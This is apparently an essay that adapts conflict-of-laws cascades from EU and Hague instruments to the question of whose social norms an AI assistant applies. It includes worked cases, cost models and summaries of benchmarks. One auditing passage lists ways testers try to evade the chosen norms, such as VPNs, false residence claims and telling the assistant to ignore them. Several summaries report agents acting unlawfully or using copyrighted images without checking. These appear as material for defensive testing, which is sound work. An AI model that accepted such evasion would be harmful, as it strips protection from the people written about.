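For spouses who have not chosen a law, the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1259/2010* (2010), or Rome III, lists four laws in order in Article 8. The court applies the law of the country where both spouses habitually live. If they live in different countries, it applies the law of their last shared residence, provided that they stopped sharing it no more than a year before the case began and one of them still lives there. Otherwise, it applies the law of their common nationality or, if they have none, its own law.

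Suppose an Italian couple live in Berlin until the husband moves to Madrid. If the wife stays in Berlin and files for divorce eight months later, German law governs, but if she waits fourteen months, Italian law does. The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, but both spouses can count it, and neither has to argue about when their connection to Berlin became too weak.

Article 10 adds a fallback that depends on what the selected law says. If that law does not provide for divorce, or gives one spouse less access to it because of their sex, the court applies its own law instead. A judge therefore has to read and evaluate the foreign law to use Article 10, whereas the four rungs require only facts about the couple.

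### Maintenance: a fallback for people who would get nothing

HCCH's *Protocol of 23 November 2007 on the Law Applicable to Maintenance Obligations* (2007) covers support payments within families. It normally applies the law of the place where the creditor, the person claiming support, habitually lives. Children claiming from their parents, and some other creditors, also have two fallbacks. If they are "unable" to obtain maintenance under the first law, the court applies its own law, and if they can't obtain it under that law either, the court applies the law of the parties' common nationality.

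Suppose a 19-year-old student lives in a country where parents owe nothing once a child turns 18, and her father lives abroad. If she sues at home, the first fallback doesn't help her, because it is the court's own law, under which she has already failed. If she sues where her father lives, the court starts with its own law and turns to the law of her home only if she would otherwise get nothing. As the rule is worded, a small award doesn't trigger the next fallback.

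Bonomi, who wrote the official explanatory report, says the negotiators designed the cascade to favour the creditor and gave the court's own law a larger role to make maintenance decisions easier to obtain. According to the Commonwealth's summary, an earlier Hague convention put common nationality ahead of the court's law.

The reversed order also depends on who starts the case. According to InterLex, a legal database, the EU's Court of Justice held that the reversed order does not apply when the father sues to reduce his payments and the creditor appears in court only to defend the case. So he can't sue first to take advantage of a rule written to help the creditor. An assistant needs the same safeguard, because the user starts nearly every interaction and the dealer starts none.

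### Digital assets: an ending that states can fill differently

UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts model rules of private law, wrote a cascade for cryptocurrencies and tokens. Its Governing Council adopted the rules in May 2023, and UNIDROIT (2023) published them that October. EAPIL's *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law Adopted* (2023) reproduces Principle 5, which decides whose law governs ownership of an asset:

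1. the law that the asset itself expressly specifies;
2. the law that the system recording the asset specifies;
3. the law of the issuer's registered seat, if the public can readily find out where that is;
4. rules that the court's own state has picked in advance, with that state's ordinary conflict rules filling any gaps.

The third factor covers an issuer only if it put the asset on the market for value and publicly identified itself and its seat. EAPIL points out that this excludes issuers who give tokens away or don't disclose their seat. The last fallback, the ordinary conflict rules, always produces a law, but not the same law everywhere, because Principle 5 contains no guidance on what those rules should be. EAPIL fears that national laws will diverge. A final fallback can therefore defeat the purpose of a shared list even if it always produces a law.

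### Three triggers

| Cascade | Missing fact | Failed condition | Unacceptable result | Last rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Not used | No sales in that country, or sales the maker couldn't foresee | Not used | The maker's home, but only for unforeseeable sales |
| Divorce | No shared residence or nationality | The last shared residence ended over a year ago, or neither spouse is still there | No divorce, or unequal access to it | The court's law |
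| Maintenance | No common nationality | Not used | The creditor gets nothing | Common nationality, if there is one |
| Digital assets | No specified law, or no issuer | The public can't readily find the issuer's seat | Not used | The court's state decides |

An assistant can use the first two triggers without taking sides, but using the result trigger always favours someone. If the assistant moved down the list whenever a norm stopped the buyer from naming the dealer's owner, it would keep going until it found a community that let her. Moving on whenever a norm failed to protect the owner would lead it to the strictest norm on the list, with the drawbacks described earlier. The Hague negotiators could favour one side because they had agreed that people who need maintenance should get it. There is no comparable agreement about cheated buyers and embarrassed dealers. The designer should therefore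 leave unacceptable results to the floor and let only missing facts and failed conditions move the assistant down the list.

The assistant therefore has to separate silence from permission. If Australians have discussed naming owners and don't mind, their norm permits it and the assistant stops there, but if they have no settled expectation, the norm doesn't cover the question and the assistant goes on. A model under pressure to please its user could easily confuse the two, so the designer should require positive evidence of permission, such as local complaints that name owners without anyone objecting.

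### Setting the conditions of each rung

The products cascade puts protection first by starting with the injured person's home, while Principle 5 puts certainty first by starting with whatever law someone has written into the asset. Each order suits its subject, because an injured person had no chance to negotiate, and a trader in tokens mostly wants to know before buying whose law applies. By the same reasoning, protection should come first when an assistant writes about someone else, and certainty when only the user is affected.

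Requiring two facts to coincide has a price, which is easy to calculate. If each of three factors gives an answer 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three fail in 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of cases. Now add a second condition to each rung that holds 60 per cent of the time. Each rung then answers in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of cases, and all three fail in 0.52³, or about 14 per cent. (The figures are invented, and real conditions tend to fail together, as with the drill sold only in South Korea, which makes things worse.)

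Despite this drawback, one second condition is worth adding. The affected person's home counts only if the task itself reveals it. Like the marketing condition for products, this keeps the norm from being a complete surprise, since the buyer has the same receipt as the assistant.

Every connecting fact also needs a date. A product claim uses the victim's residence at the time of the damage, and a divorce uses the spouses' residence at the start of the case. Under the maintenance protocol, when a creditor moves, the new country's law applies from the moment of the move. But under Principle 5, a later change in the applicable law doesn't affect existing property rights. For an assistant, the natural date is when it writes or acts, and a later move shouldn't turn an old post into a breach.

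A user's stored country can become outdated. If 3 per cent of users move to another country each year and none of them updates the setting, 14 per cent of the stored answers are wrong after five years (1 − 0.97⁵). Asking users to confirm their country once a year keeps that figure near 3 per cent.

Drafters easily forget to include a rule for ties. Article 8 of Rome III has none for spouses who share two nationalities. When a factor depends on facts about the user, the assistant can treat a tie as no answer and move to the next factor, as with the programmer whose life has no single centre. If it did the same for the people affected, two owners with opposed norms would each lose their protection because of the other. The assistant can avoid this by splitting the text or choosing the version that is easier to correct. It shouldn't ask the buyer to break the tie, since she has a reason to prefer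 one of the answers.

### A last rung that cannot fail

Courts usually end a cascade with their own law, which always exists and which the judge knows. An assistant has no court whose law can serve as the last fallback, so the designer has to find a substitute.

| Last rung | Can it fail? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A shared default, meaning one published set of norms that many operators adopt | Only on questions it doesn't cover | Somebody has to write it, and the result will resemble some community's habits |
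| The operator's home | Only on questions its norms don't cover | It applies one community's norms to strangers |
| Asking the user | Yes | She may not answer or may not know, and may gain from a false answer |
| Declining | No | Doing nothing can break a norm too, such as the Greek duty to warn |

A shared default would best serve Savigny's aim of uniform results, but nobody has published one. Asking should come just before the last fallback, because it often works but can't be relied on. For private content and posts the user can edit later, the best last fallback available now is the norms of the operator's home. If those norms don't cover the question, the assistant can use the version that is easiest to correct. For an action that nobody can undo, it should decline and explain what information is missing.

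### Where choice belongs

The simplest connecting factor is an agreement about which norms apply. Under Article 14 of Rome II, the two sides to an accident may choose any law afterwards. They may choose beforehand only if both are in business and negotiated the choice freely. The choice "shall not prejudice the rights of third parties", so a driver and the pedestrian he hit can't pick a law that makes his insurer pay more. If every element of the case except the chosen law lies in one country, the parties can't contract out of that country's mandatory rules either.

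Consumers get a further safeguard under Article 6 of Rome I, the EU's regulation on contracts. It applies when a business operates in the consumer's home country or aims its services there. The contract may still name another law, but the consumer keeps any protection she cannot sign away under the law of her habitual residence. For example, an Italian who rents web hosting from an American company that targets Italian customers can accept a clause choosing New York law and still rely on Italian consumer rules of this kind.

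Family law instead limits which laws the parties may choose. Under Rome III, spouses may choose the law of a place where they live or recently lived together, the law of either spouse's nationality, or the law of the court. The maintenance protocol has a similar list, but the parties can't choose from it when the maintenance is for anyone under 18 or for an adult unable to protect their own interests. A choice under the protocol also doesn't apply if it would lead to manifestly unfair results, unless both parties were fully informed when they made it.

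An AI user can have more freedom than that over private content, where a strange choice harms nobody else. The Greek buyer may ask for Canadian manners in her diary because she likes them. An operator may also choose the norms within its own service. For example, a bank can have its assistant address everyone formally. But the operator's terms and conditions shouldn't take away any protection a user has at home, and a child shouldn't lose those protections through a choice of their own.

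Neither of them can choose for the dealer. Principle 5 treats anyone who acquires or otherwise deals with a digital asset as consenting to the law supplied by the asset, the system or the issuer's seat. This is tolerable for someone who buys a token, since they could read the record first and walk away. The same reasoning doesn't extend to everyone an operator's assistant mentions. The dealer has no chance to refuse the operator's terms beforehand, because he finds out about the assistant, if ever, when a customer shows him the post.

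He can waive his own protection, though. If his website invites unhappy customers to contact him by name in public, the assistant may rely on that invitation, as long as the evidence comes from him and not from the buyer.

In all four legal instruments, a valid choice can displace the normal list of factors, and for products, digital assets and divorce it is natural to put that choice first. An assistant's designer should treat choice differently, because in law the people who choose are usually the people who bear the result, whereas a user's choice can also affect others. The user's choice should replace her habitual residence wherever residence appears in the list. For private content, residence comes first, so her choice decides almost everything. For a post about the dealer, her residence comes after his home and the venue, so her choice takes effect only if neither of those gives an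 answer.

### The escape clause

Any fixed list of factors sometimes gives a silly answer. Article 4(3) of Rome II therefore lets a court depart from the usual law when the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. The regulation's example is an existing relationship between the parties, such as a contract, that is closely connected with the harm. In the preamble, the legislators present the clause as a compromise between legal certainty and justice in the individual case.

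Whether a clause like this helps depends on how good the list already is. Let w be the share of cases in which the cascade picks the wrong community, c the share of those that the clause puts right, and f the share of correct results that it wrongly overturns. The clause improves the total only if

w × c > (1 − w) × f.

Suppose the cascade gives the wrong result in 10 cases out of 100, and the clause corrects 60 per cent of those, or 6 cases. If the clause also overturns 5 per cent of the 90 correct results, it adds 4.5 errors. The net gain is 1.5 cases, and to get it the assistant departs from the published cascade in about 10 cases out of 100. If the clause overturned more than 6.7 per cent of the correct results, the cascade would do better without it. This limit falls as the cascade becomes more accurate. If the cascade is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases and the clause still corrects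 60 per cent of them, the limit is 1.2 per cent.

A model deciding alone is unlikely to be that careful. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that AI systems may struggle even with ordinary factors such as habitual residence, because judges normally apply them with discretion and attention to context. An escape clause depends almost entirely on discretion and context, and the model would have only the buyer's account.

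In a court, the person who would lose from the usual rule can ask for the exception. Under the maintenance protocol, a court in a dispute between former spouses looks for a law with a closer connection to the marriage only if one of them objects. This suggests four people or bodies who might invoke the exception for an AI.

- *The user* is present and knows the facts, but can't have the final word on an exception that reduces someone else's protection.
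- *The affected person* has the best claim to object but usually can do so only afterwards. A complaint should then lead to a correction of the post, and to a look at the rule that produced it.
- *The operator* can review batches of odd results and rewrite the rung. This is slow, but the outcome is a public rule that treats the next case alike.
- *The assistant* can act in time, but only on grounds that the designer has listed in advance.

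The list of grounds could begin with the one in Rome II, a prior relationship between the parties. If the buyer's pasted messages show that she and the dealer both belong to a collectors' club with its own way of handling complaints, the assistant follows the club's norms rather than Australia's, because both of them accepted those norms before they fell out. The assistant shouldn't go outside the list merely because the case feels closer to Greece. If it suspects a bad result for a reason not on the list, it can tell the user, wait if that does no harm, and flag the case for the operator.

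### When one community's norms point to another's

Courts discovered long ago that references between laws can run in circles. Markovich, in *On the Formal Structure of Rules in Conflict of Laws*, tells the true story of Sándor Farkas, a Hungarian who moved to France and became a French citizen but still owned a house in the Hungarian countryside. After his death, his siblings asked a Hungarian notary to settle who inherited the house. Hungarian law referred the inheritance to his personal law at death, which was French. French conflict rules referred houses and land to the law of the place where they stood, which was Hungary, so a notary who followed every reference would never have finished. Lawyers call such a reference back *renvoi*.

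The same could happen to an assistant applying forum norms. Suppose members of the camera forum expect each person to complain the way people do in their home country, while people in Greece believe a guest should follow the host's rules. For a Greek member, the forum's norms refer the assistant to Greek norms, which refer it back to the forum's.

Markovich writes an ordinary norm as a pair (a, x): in situation a, do x. A conflict rule has a different form, (A, N), in which A is a whole field such as inheritance and N is an entire legal system. The loop arises because N contains conflict rules of its own. To stop it, the rule can select the system without them:

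(A, N \ N_CoL),

where N_CoL stands for the conflict rules inside N. Rome II, Rome III and the maintenance protocol all do this, by defining the selected law to exclude its rules of private international law. Hungary had the same rule at the time but added an exception: if the foreign law referred back to Hungary, Hungarian law applied and the matter ended there. So the notary could use the law she knew.

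In *A Logical Model of Private International Law*, Dung and Sartor (2010) use modular argumentation to model how legal systems refer to one another. Each legal system is a separate module containing its ordinary rules and its rules on which courts may hear a case and which law they apply. A program works through a case as a judge would, for example one in which a British software company sues an Italian customer in Italy for a large sum that the contract fixes as compensation for non-payment.

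1. The program asks the Italian module whether Italian courts can hear the case. They can, because the customer is Italian.
2. It asks the Italian module whose law governs the contract. The answer is English law, because the British company supplies the software.
3. It sends the actual question, whether the customer owes the full sum, to the English module.
4. The English module answers that the customer does, and the Italian court orders payment.

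An Italian judge applying Italian law could have reduced the sum. If one database held both countries' rules, "pay in full" and "the judge may reduce it" would contradict each other, and the program would need a reason to rank them. Separate modules avoid the contradiction because only one receives the question. The fuller version, *The modular logic of private international law* (2011), also covers disputed interpretations. Where lawyers disagree about a rule, the program can apply each reading and report every outcome. An assistant unsure whether a text is a private draft or a post could do the same, and leave the question open if both readings lead to the same norm.

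However, the model doesn't resolve circular references. Dung and Sartor set chains of references aside and leave out a module's rules on jurisdiction and choice of law when they send it a question, an omission Markovich also notes. The contract rules Dung and Sartor were modelling already excluded renvoi, so the simplification did no harm there.

Other researchers have since turned conflict rules into working software. Contissa and Sartor wrote some of them in the programming language Prolog (*Legal Knowledge Representation in the domain of Private International Law*), and Calegari, Contissa and colleagues built a tool that reasons with the rules of several legal systems (*Arg-tuProlog*). Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues offer a framework that covers the earlier models' patterns of reasoning and has efficient algorithms (*Computing Private International Law*). A designer can therefore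 run the cascade as ordinary code and leave the language model to establish the facts and write the text. Dung and Sartor suggest a use beyond courts, for software agents from differently regulated online societies, and Markovich suggests another, for AI systems whose stakeholders hold different moral rules.

An assistant's safest default is to ignore one community's references to another's norms, but this can misrepresent the first community. If Greeks think guests should follow the house's rules, they wouldn't want Greek complaint customs applied on the forum. The assistant can respect this without following the reference by treating a community that disclaims the question as having no norm on it and moving to the next factor on the list. Because it only moves down the list, it finishes a list of five factors in at most five steps.

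### Two complete orders

The same five factors can make very different cascades depending on their order. One cascade starts with the person affected and another with the user's location, and both end with the operator's home.

| Rung | Affected person first | User's location first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The affected person's home, if the task reveals it | The user's location when the conversation starts |
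| 2 | The venue | The user's habitual residence |
| 3 | The user's chosen community or habitual residence | The venue |
| 4 | The user's location | The affected person's home, if the task reveals it |
| 5 | The operator's home | The operator's home |

Rome II normally starts with the place of damage, so it needs a special rule for two people who live in the same country. The order that starts with the affected person's home gets the same result without a special rule, because a home country shared by both people is also the affected person's home.

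The two orders part ways as soon as the buyer travels.

| Request | Affected person first | User's location first |
|---|---|---|
| From Kyoto, she posts the warning and asks whether to name the Australian owner | Australian norms | Japanese norms |
| From Kyoto, she posts about a shop whose country she doesn't know | The forum's norms | Japanese norms |
| From Kyoto, she writes in her diary | Greek norms | Japanese norms |
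| From Kyoto, she writes to a local restaurant about her bill | Japanese norms | Japanese norms |
| Back in Athens, she writes to the restaurant again | Japanese norms | Greek norms |

One advantage of starting with the user's location is that the assistant needs only one lookup, which nearly always identifies the right country, and no facts about strangers. Users and regulators can also predict the result, and the assistant has less to misjudge. When the dissident writes from exile about the commander who ordered the beating, his new country's norms apply at once. If the order started with the affected person instead, the dissident would depend on the assistant correctly applying the exception for people in public office. That order would also select Dutch norms, which suit neither side, if the dealer's receipt showed only a Dutch warehouse.

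But the user's location is available so often that, if it comes first, the other factors hardly matter. Suppose that out of 100 requests to write about somebody, the assistant can locate the user in 97, and the task reveals the affected person's home in 40. With location first, at most three requests reach the later factors, so the affected person's home, in fourth place, decides almost none. With the affected person's home first, it decides 40, and the remaining 60 pass to the venue and then to facts about the user. Factors that fit well but are rarely available should therefore come before factors that are nearly always available, since the assistant can move to the next factor when one is missing. The affected person's home can still do damage when it points to the wrong community, as with the warehouse, so it needs a strict test of what counts as revealing a home.

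For content about or sent to other people, the order that starts with the affected person is better, even though its results are harder for the user to predict. Before posting, the assistant can partly make up for this by telling the user which community it has selected. Private content affects nobody else and has no venue, so in practice the same order starts with the user's own choice or residence.

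## A complete hierarchy applied to cases and tested

The hierarchy below combines the preferred order, the floor, the four types of interaction and the fallbacks. It is an illustration built from the preceding sections, and no standards body or AI company has adopted it.

1. *Floor.* Refuse whatever the floor prohibits, and obey the law that binds the operator and the user. Each statute defines its own reach, so the later steps select norms only for what the law leaves open.
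2. *Type.* Split the request into issues and sort each one into advice, private content, content about or sent to others, or an action. For advice, use the place the user is asking about and stop. For private content, go straight to step 5.
3. *Affected person.* Use the norms of that person's home, if the task reveals where it is and the issue isn't their conduct in public office. For an action, use the place where it takes direct effect.
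4. *Venue.* Use the norms of the smallest online community that has one on the point. Try this step before step 3 when the person affected is a fellow member, or when an action's consequences stay inside the venue.
5. *Valid choice.* Use the community the user has chosen for this subject. Skip this step if the task shows that someone else involved belongs to a different community.
6. *Residence.* Use the country where the user says she lives.
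7. *Location.* Use the country she is in when the conversation starts, unless a VPN hides it.
8. *Shared default.* Use a published default if one exists. Until then, use the norms of the operator's home and tell the user. If the request is for an action that nobody can undo, decline and explain what information is missing.

A step gives an answer only if the assistant knows the fact that the step depends on and the community has a norm covering the conduct, including one that permits it. In steps 5 to 7, the assistant asks the user a question if the benefit of a better answer outweighs the annoyance of being asked.

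### Six cases

The social norms in these cases are invented, but the laws are real.

| Case | Steps tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Tenancy.* A woman in Cologne asks in Turkish how much notice she must give to leave her flat | Floor: no objection. Type: advice, so the place is wherever the flat is. She hasn't said, so the assistant assumes Germany from her location and tells her | German tenancy law |
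| *Photograph.* A man in Toronto wants a realistic picture of a former colleague asleep at her desk, for a slideshow. He mentions that she now lives in Seoul | Floor: no objection. Type: content about someone else. Affected person: lives in South Korea | Korean norms: ask her first |
| *Forum.* A user in Brazil tells her agent to correct another member's bad advice on a Japanese forum for model railways | Floor: no objection. Type: content sent to others. Venue, tried first because the other person is a member: has a rule on bots | The forum's norms: get permission to post |
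| *Group chat.* Three cousins live in Lagos, Lyon and Manchester. The one in Manchester wants the assistant to remind the one in Lyon, in the chat, that he owes money for a holiday let | Floor: no objection. Type: content sent to others. Venue, tried first: the assistant can't see how the family handles debts, and the user isn't sure. Affected person: lives in France | French norms: remind him privately |
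| *VPN.* An anonymous user wants a note to go with a present for her child's teacher, and asks whether to add cash | Floor: no objection. Type: content sent to others. Affected person: home unknown. Venue: none. Choice: none. Residence: she ignores the question. Location: hidden. Default: the operator's home | Maltese norms, with a statement that the assistant has assumed them |
| *Inheritance.* A Muslim woman in Marseille asks what share of her late father's estate she will get. He lived there too. She has declared her community, but only for meals and fasting | Floor: no objection. Type: advice, so the place is where the father lived | French inheritance law |

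In the tenancy case, following the language of the question could cost the tenant money, because a tenant in Germany usually has to give about three months' notice, while a tenant in Turkey can usually leave at the end of a fixed term with 15 days' notice. A harder problem arises if she asks the assistant to write to a landlord who also belongs to Cologne's Turkish community, has always settled things with her over tea, and would take a formal letter as an insult. German law requires notice in writing, so she has to send a letter. But step 3 also selects German manners for its wording, because it depends only on the country he lives in. The designer could let step 3 select smaller communities, but the assistant would then have to infer the landlord's ethnicity from his messages. It would be easier to accept the user's word about someone else when it makes the message more considerate towards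 them. If she says he would like a phone call first, the assistant can suggest one without checking his background.

The colleague in Seoul is protected only because the man mentioned where she lives. If he hadn't, the assistant would have reached step 6 and made the picture under Canadian norms, which in this example allow such jokes. The floor could require consent for all realistic fakes of private people, which would protect her either way but would also block many birthday jokes that nobody minds. A less restrictive option is for the assistant to ask every time whether the person has agreed. This adds one question per picture and still depends on an honest answer.

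The railway forum requires bots to get the moderators' permission, a rule its members wrote years ago with spam programs in mind. The agent treats the ambiguous rule as applying to it and asks for permission. If no moderator replies for four days, someone may follow the bad advice and burn out a motor. The agent could instead draft the correction for its user to check and post herself. A human member is then responsible for the text, but members can no longer easily tell which posts a machine drafted, so the draft should include any disclosure the rules require.

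In the group chat, the result would change if the user said that her family always discusses debts in front of everyone. The chat would then have its own norm, and the venue's norms come first between members. But she has a motive to say this, because she wants her money and a public reminder puts more pressure on her cousin. The assistant could check her claim against the chat's history, but it would be reading messages from two people who never agreed to that. It seems better to start with the private reminder, because she can still raise the matter in the group later. The drawbacks are some delay and that the cousin in Lagos, who has paid, doesn't see that anyone is chasing the debt.

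The anonymous user gets Maltese manners only because the operator works in Malta. This hardly matters for the note. Cash is riskier because some schools forbid staff to accept it, so the assistant leaves it out and offers to check the rules if she names a country. Requiring every user to register a country would make the default less common, but it would expose dissidents and invite false answers. If Maltese norms let users say more about other people than their own norms do, some will also turn on a VPN to get them. The designer can remove most of that incentive by using the version that is easiest to correct whenever content about someone else reaches step 8. People who use a VPN for ordinary privacy would then get more cautious text than they need.

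The inheritance question has a clear legal answer. Under European Union rules, the law of the country where the father last habitually lived normally governs his estate, unless he chose the law of his nationality. French law gives sons and daughters equal shares, but traditional Islamic rules give a son twice as much as a daughter. The woman's declaration covers only food and fasting, so the assistant doesn't mention the religious rule. That respects her choice, but it may leave her unprepared for a brother who expects two thirds. The assistant could tell everyone who asks about inheritance that relatives may expect a division that differs from the legal one, and offer to explain. This adds a sentence that many users don't need, but it requires no data about religion. If the father had lived in India, the assistant would have to ask about his religion, because Indian inheritance law depends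 on it.

### Deciding whom to ask

An operator can apply the earlier rule for when to ask to all its users at once. Suppose it has 480 users and knows only their IP addresses. For 120 of them the stakes are high, and applying the wrong norm costs 20. For the other 360 it costs 1. The other figures are the same as before: 10 per cent errors when guessing, 3 per cent when asking, and a cost of 0.5 per question. (All are invented.)

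| Policy | Cost of questions | Wrong norms, high stakes | Wrong norms, low stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 120 × 0.10 × 20 = 240 | 360 × 0.10 × 1 = 36 | 276 |
| Ask everyone | 480 × 0.5 = 240 | 120 × 0.03 × 20 = 72 | 360 × 0.03 × 1 = 10.8 | 322.8 |
| Ask only the high-stakes users | 120 × 0.5 = 60 | 120 × 0.03 × 20 = 72 | 360 × 0.10 × 1 = 36 | 168 |

Asking everyone is worse than never asking, because questioning the 360 low-stakes users costs 180 and prevents only 25.2 in harm. Asking only the high-stakes users is much the best policy, but the assistant first has to recognise them. Each high-stakes user it fails to ask adds 0.9 to the total, and each low-stakes user it asks unnecessarily adds 0.43. If it misjudges a share *e* of both groups, the total is

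168 + 120 × 0.9 × *e* + 360 × 0.43 × *e* = 168 + 262.8 × *e*.

If the assistant misjudges a fifth of each group, the total is about 221. The policy does better than never asking as long as the assistant misjudges fewer than about 41 per cent of users, so even a crude way of sorting them is useful.

### Auditing the choice of norms

Outsiders can test much of this without seeing inside the model by using pairs of prompts that differ in one fact. If the camera buyer sends the same request from Athens and then from Kyoto, the assistant should treat the dealer the same way both times. If the dealer's receipt shows an address in Malta instead of Australia, the text the assistant writes should change. An auditor needs both kinds of pair, because an assistant that ignored every fact would pass the first test and one that reacted to every fact would pass the second.

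The auditor can also give the assistant invented norms that leave visible traces, such as withholding a name or sending a private message first, so that the output shows which community's norms the assistant applied. If each pair independently has a 2 per cent chance of showing a fault, a test with 150 pairs has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

The operator should also report what share of requests each step resolves. If the default's share jumps from 2 to 15 per cent after an update, the assistant has probably stopped detecting some signal. A high share at step 3 could mean that the assistant often finds the affected person's home, or that it has started guessing. The auditor therefore has to check a sample of cases from each step, and should take as many from the rare steps as from the common ones.

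An average error rate can hide a high error rate in a small community. Suppose 24 of the 480 users live in a country where guesses are wrong 70 per cent of the time. If guesses are wrong 6.8 per cent of the time for everyone else, the overall error rate is still 10 per cent. For those 24 users, asking a question is worthwhile even when the stakes are low, because guessing has an average loss of 0.7 and asking has a loss of 0.53.

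Models also tend to be less accurate about smaller jurisdictions. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models with web search on 4,097 questions about public services and rules in Canada, the United States and Australia. Average accuracy was 65.6 per cent on federal questions, 62.6 per cent on state or provincial ones and 56.7 per cent on local ones. The gap varied a great deal between models. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 points worse, so an auditor has to measure the gap for the model in use.

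To test for evasion, the auditor can pay people to try to get a forbidden result, such as a post that names the dealer's owner. These testers may use a VPN, lie about where they live, crop the receipt, open a new forum or tell the assistant to ignore Australian customs. The useful figure is the share of attempts that reduce someone else's protection.

Finally, the auditor should send the same request in several languages with the facts unchanged, as Wang and Suresh did in English and Chinese. *WildSEEK* (2026) has a scoring rule that suits requests that don't indicate the user's country. An answer fails if it treats American agencies, dollar amounts or legal concepts as the norm, unless it says prominently that they are American or tells the user to check local rules. An auditor would need a similar list for every other country a model might assume.

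Language seems to matter much less once the question names the law. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models, in both Arabic and English, which article of a data protection law covers a given matter. They named the right article 94 to 100 per cent of the time for the European Union's GDPR. For Saudi Arabia's equivalent, they did so only 7 to 40 per cent of the time, and asking in English instead of Arabic made little difference. Alrajeh collected only about half of the planned answers because of usage limits, but the missing answers can't explain such a large gap between the two laws. Naming the selected community in the model's instructions should therefore reduce the effect of language, but it won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

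### Choosing the wrong norms or misapplying the right ones

If the assistant names the dealer's owner in the camera post, it may have chosen Greek norms by mistake, or it may have chosen Australian norms correctly but missed that the shop's registered name includes the owner's surname. The first error calls for a change to the cascade or its signals, and the second calls for a better model or better information about Australia.

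The auditor can distinguish errors in choosing norms from errors in applying them by rerunning each failed request with the correct community specified. If the error disappears, the assistant probably chose the wrong norms, and if it remains, the assistant can't apply the right ones. Each version needs several runs because models often answer the same question differently.

A wrong answer that matches another state's rule may not mean that the model confused the two states. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about three income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. For each limit, the questions differed only in the place they named, covering all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Many wrong answers matched another state's current limit. For example, Claude gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as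 41 per cent of the federal poverty level, which is Iowa's limit. But that was also Oklahoma's limit in 2018, so Claude may have given an outdated figure.

Counting every such match gave 37 cases of substitution for Claude and 47 for GPT, out of 153 questions. After Feng checked each state's own earlier limits and other ways of stating them, 10 cases remained for Claude and 25 for GPT. An auditor of social norms could make the same mistake, because an answer that looks Greek may be what Australians expected ten years ago.

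Official answer keys can be wrong too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested a legal search system on unemployment law in all 50 states and found that the US Department of Labor's own compilation left out a meaningful number of valid provisions. Correcting for these omissions raised the system's measured accuracy from 83 to 92 per cent.

### How often models misapply the right norms

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in cases where the choice of law was never in doubt. Each agent worked for an organisation in the European Union and received a harmless-sounding request that it could carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The researchers wrote 60 requests and used a model to expand them to 600, covering data protection, copyright, consumer protection, competition, discrimination and scientific misconduct. They checked each agent's first commands to its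 software tools against a list of what EU law allows.

Seven models acted lawfully in 38.1 per cent (Qwen3 14B) to 55.3 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of trials. Putting the relevant law into Gemini's instructions and telling it to comply made almost no difference. The precise ranking means little, because the margins of error are around nine points either way. The expanded requests also varied in quality. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest.

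An earlier experiment, run in late 2024, suggests that such errors are more common for some places than for others. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (*Place Matters*, 2025) took 100 legal problems that people had posted on Reddit and removed any sign of where they happened. They told three models that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked them to name a relevant law and summarize it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual text of the laws.

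| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The problems were the same, so the differences can't be due to Sydney's residents asking harder questions. Some of the minor errors were only a wrong subsection number. But the models never summarised the New South Wales tenancy act correctly in 32 attempts, while they got Australia's national employment act wrong about 39 per cent of the time. Curran and colleagues suspect that larger jurisdictions appear more often in training data, though they had no access to that data.

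Newer models do better on some tests of this kind. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, asked 24 models to spot hidden compliance risks under Chinese and EU law. GPT 5.5 scored 79.3 out of 100 and three human legal experts averaged 72.8, although the experts answered only a small sample of the questions. Most models scored below 60. Another AI model marked the answers, and recognising a risk in a question is easier than avoiding it during a task.

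Agents often fail at the second. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright, and the agents could tell which by opening a picture's data file. When the instructions didn't mention copyright, the 11 models chose a protected picture in 38 to 50 per cent of runs, and human participants did so about 36 per cent of the time. When the instructions said to respect copyright, the rates fell to 10 to 25 per cent for the models and 0 to 7 per cent for the humans. In about 45 of a sample of 100 violations, the agent had never opened the data file.

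A reminder helped far more in that experiment than the text of the law did in *EU-Agent-Bench*. One likely reason is that the copyright task required only a single check, which the agents already knew how to make. The designer should therefore turn a selected norm into a specific check wherever possible, such as "Find out whether this text names the owner", which is more useful to an assistant than a page about Australian manners.

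The copyright experiment also shows why evasion tests need to cover plain requests to ignore a norm. When users said not to worry about licences, every proprietary model chose fewer protected pictures than when users didn't mention copyright, while the models with downloadable weights chose more. Hui and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning licences may have made the proprietary models more careful.

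A model that works with several communities' norms at once can confuse them, and a test on one community would miss this. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6 per cent of the time when the question named one jurisdiction, but when it had to match several conclusions to the three jurisdictions, it got all three right only 43.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right 86.9 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6's low score is somewhat puzzling, since the researchers had kept only questions on which three earlier models, including GPT-5.5, agreed. Even so, it is a reason for the software to give the model only the selected community's norms rather than a comparison of all the candidates.

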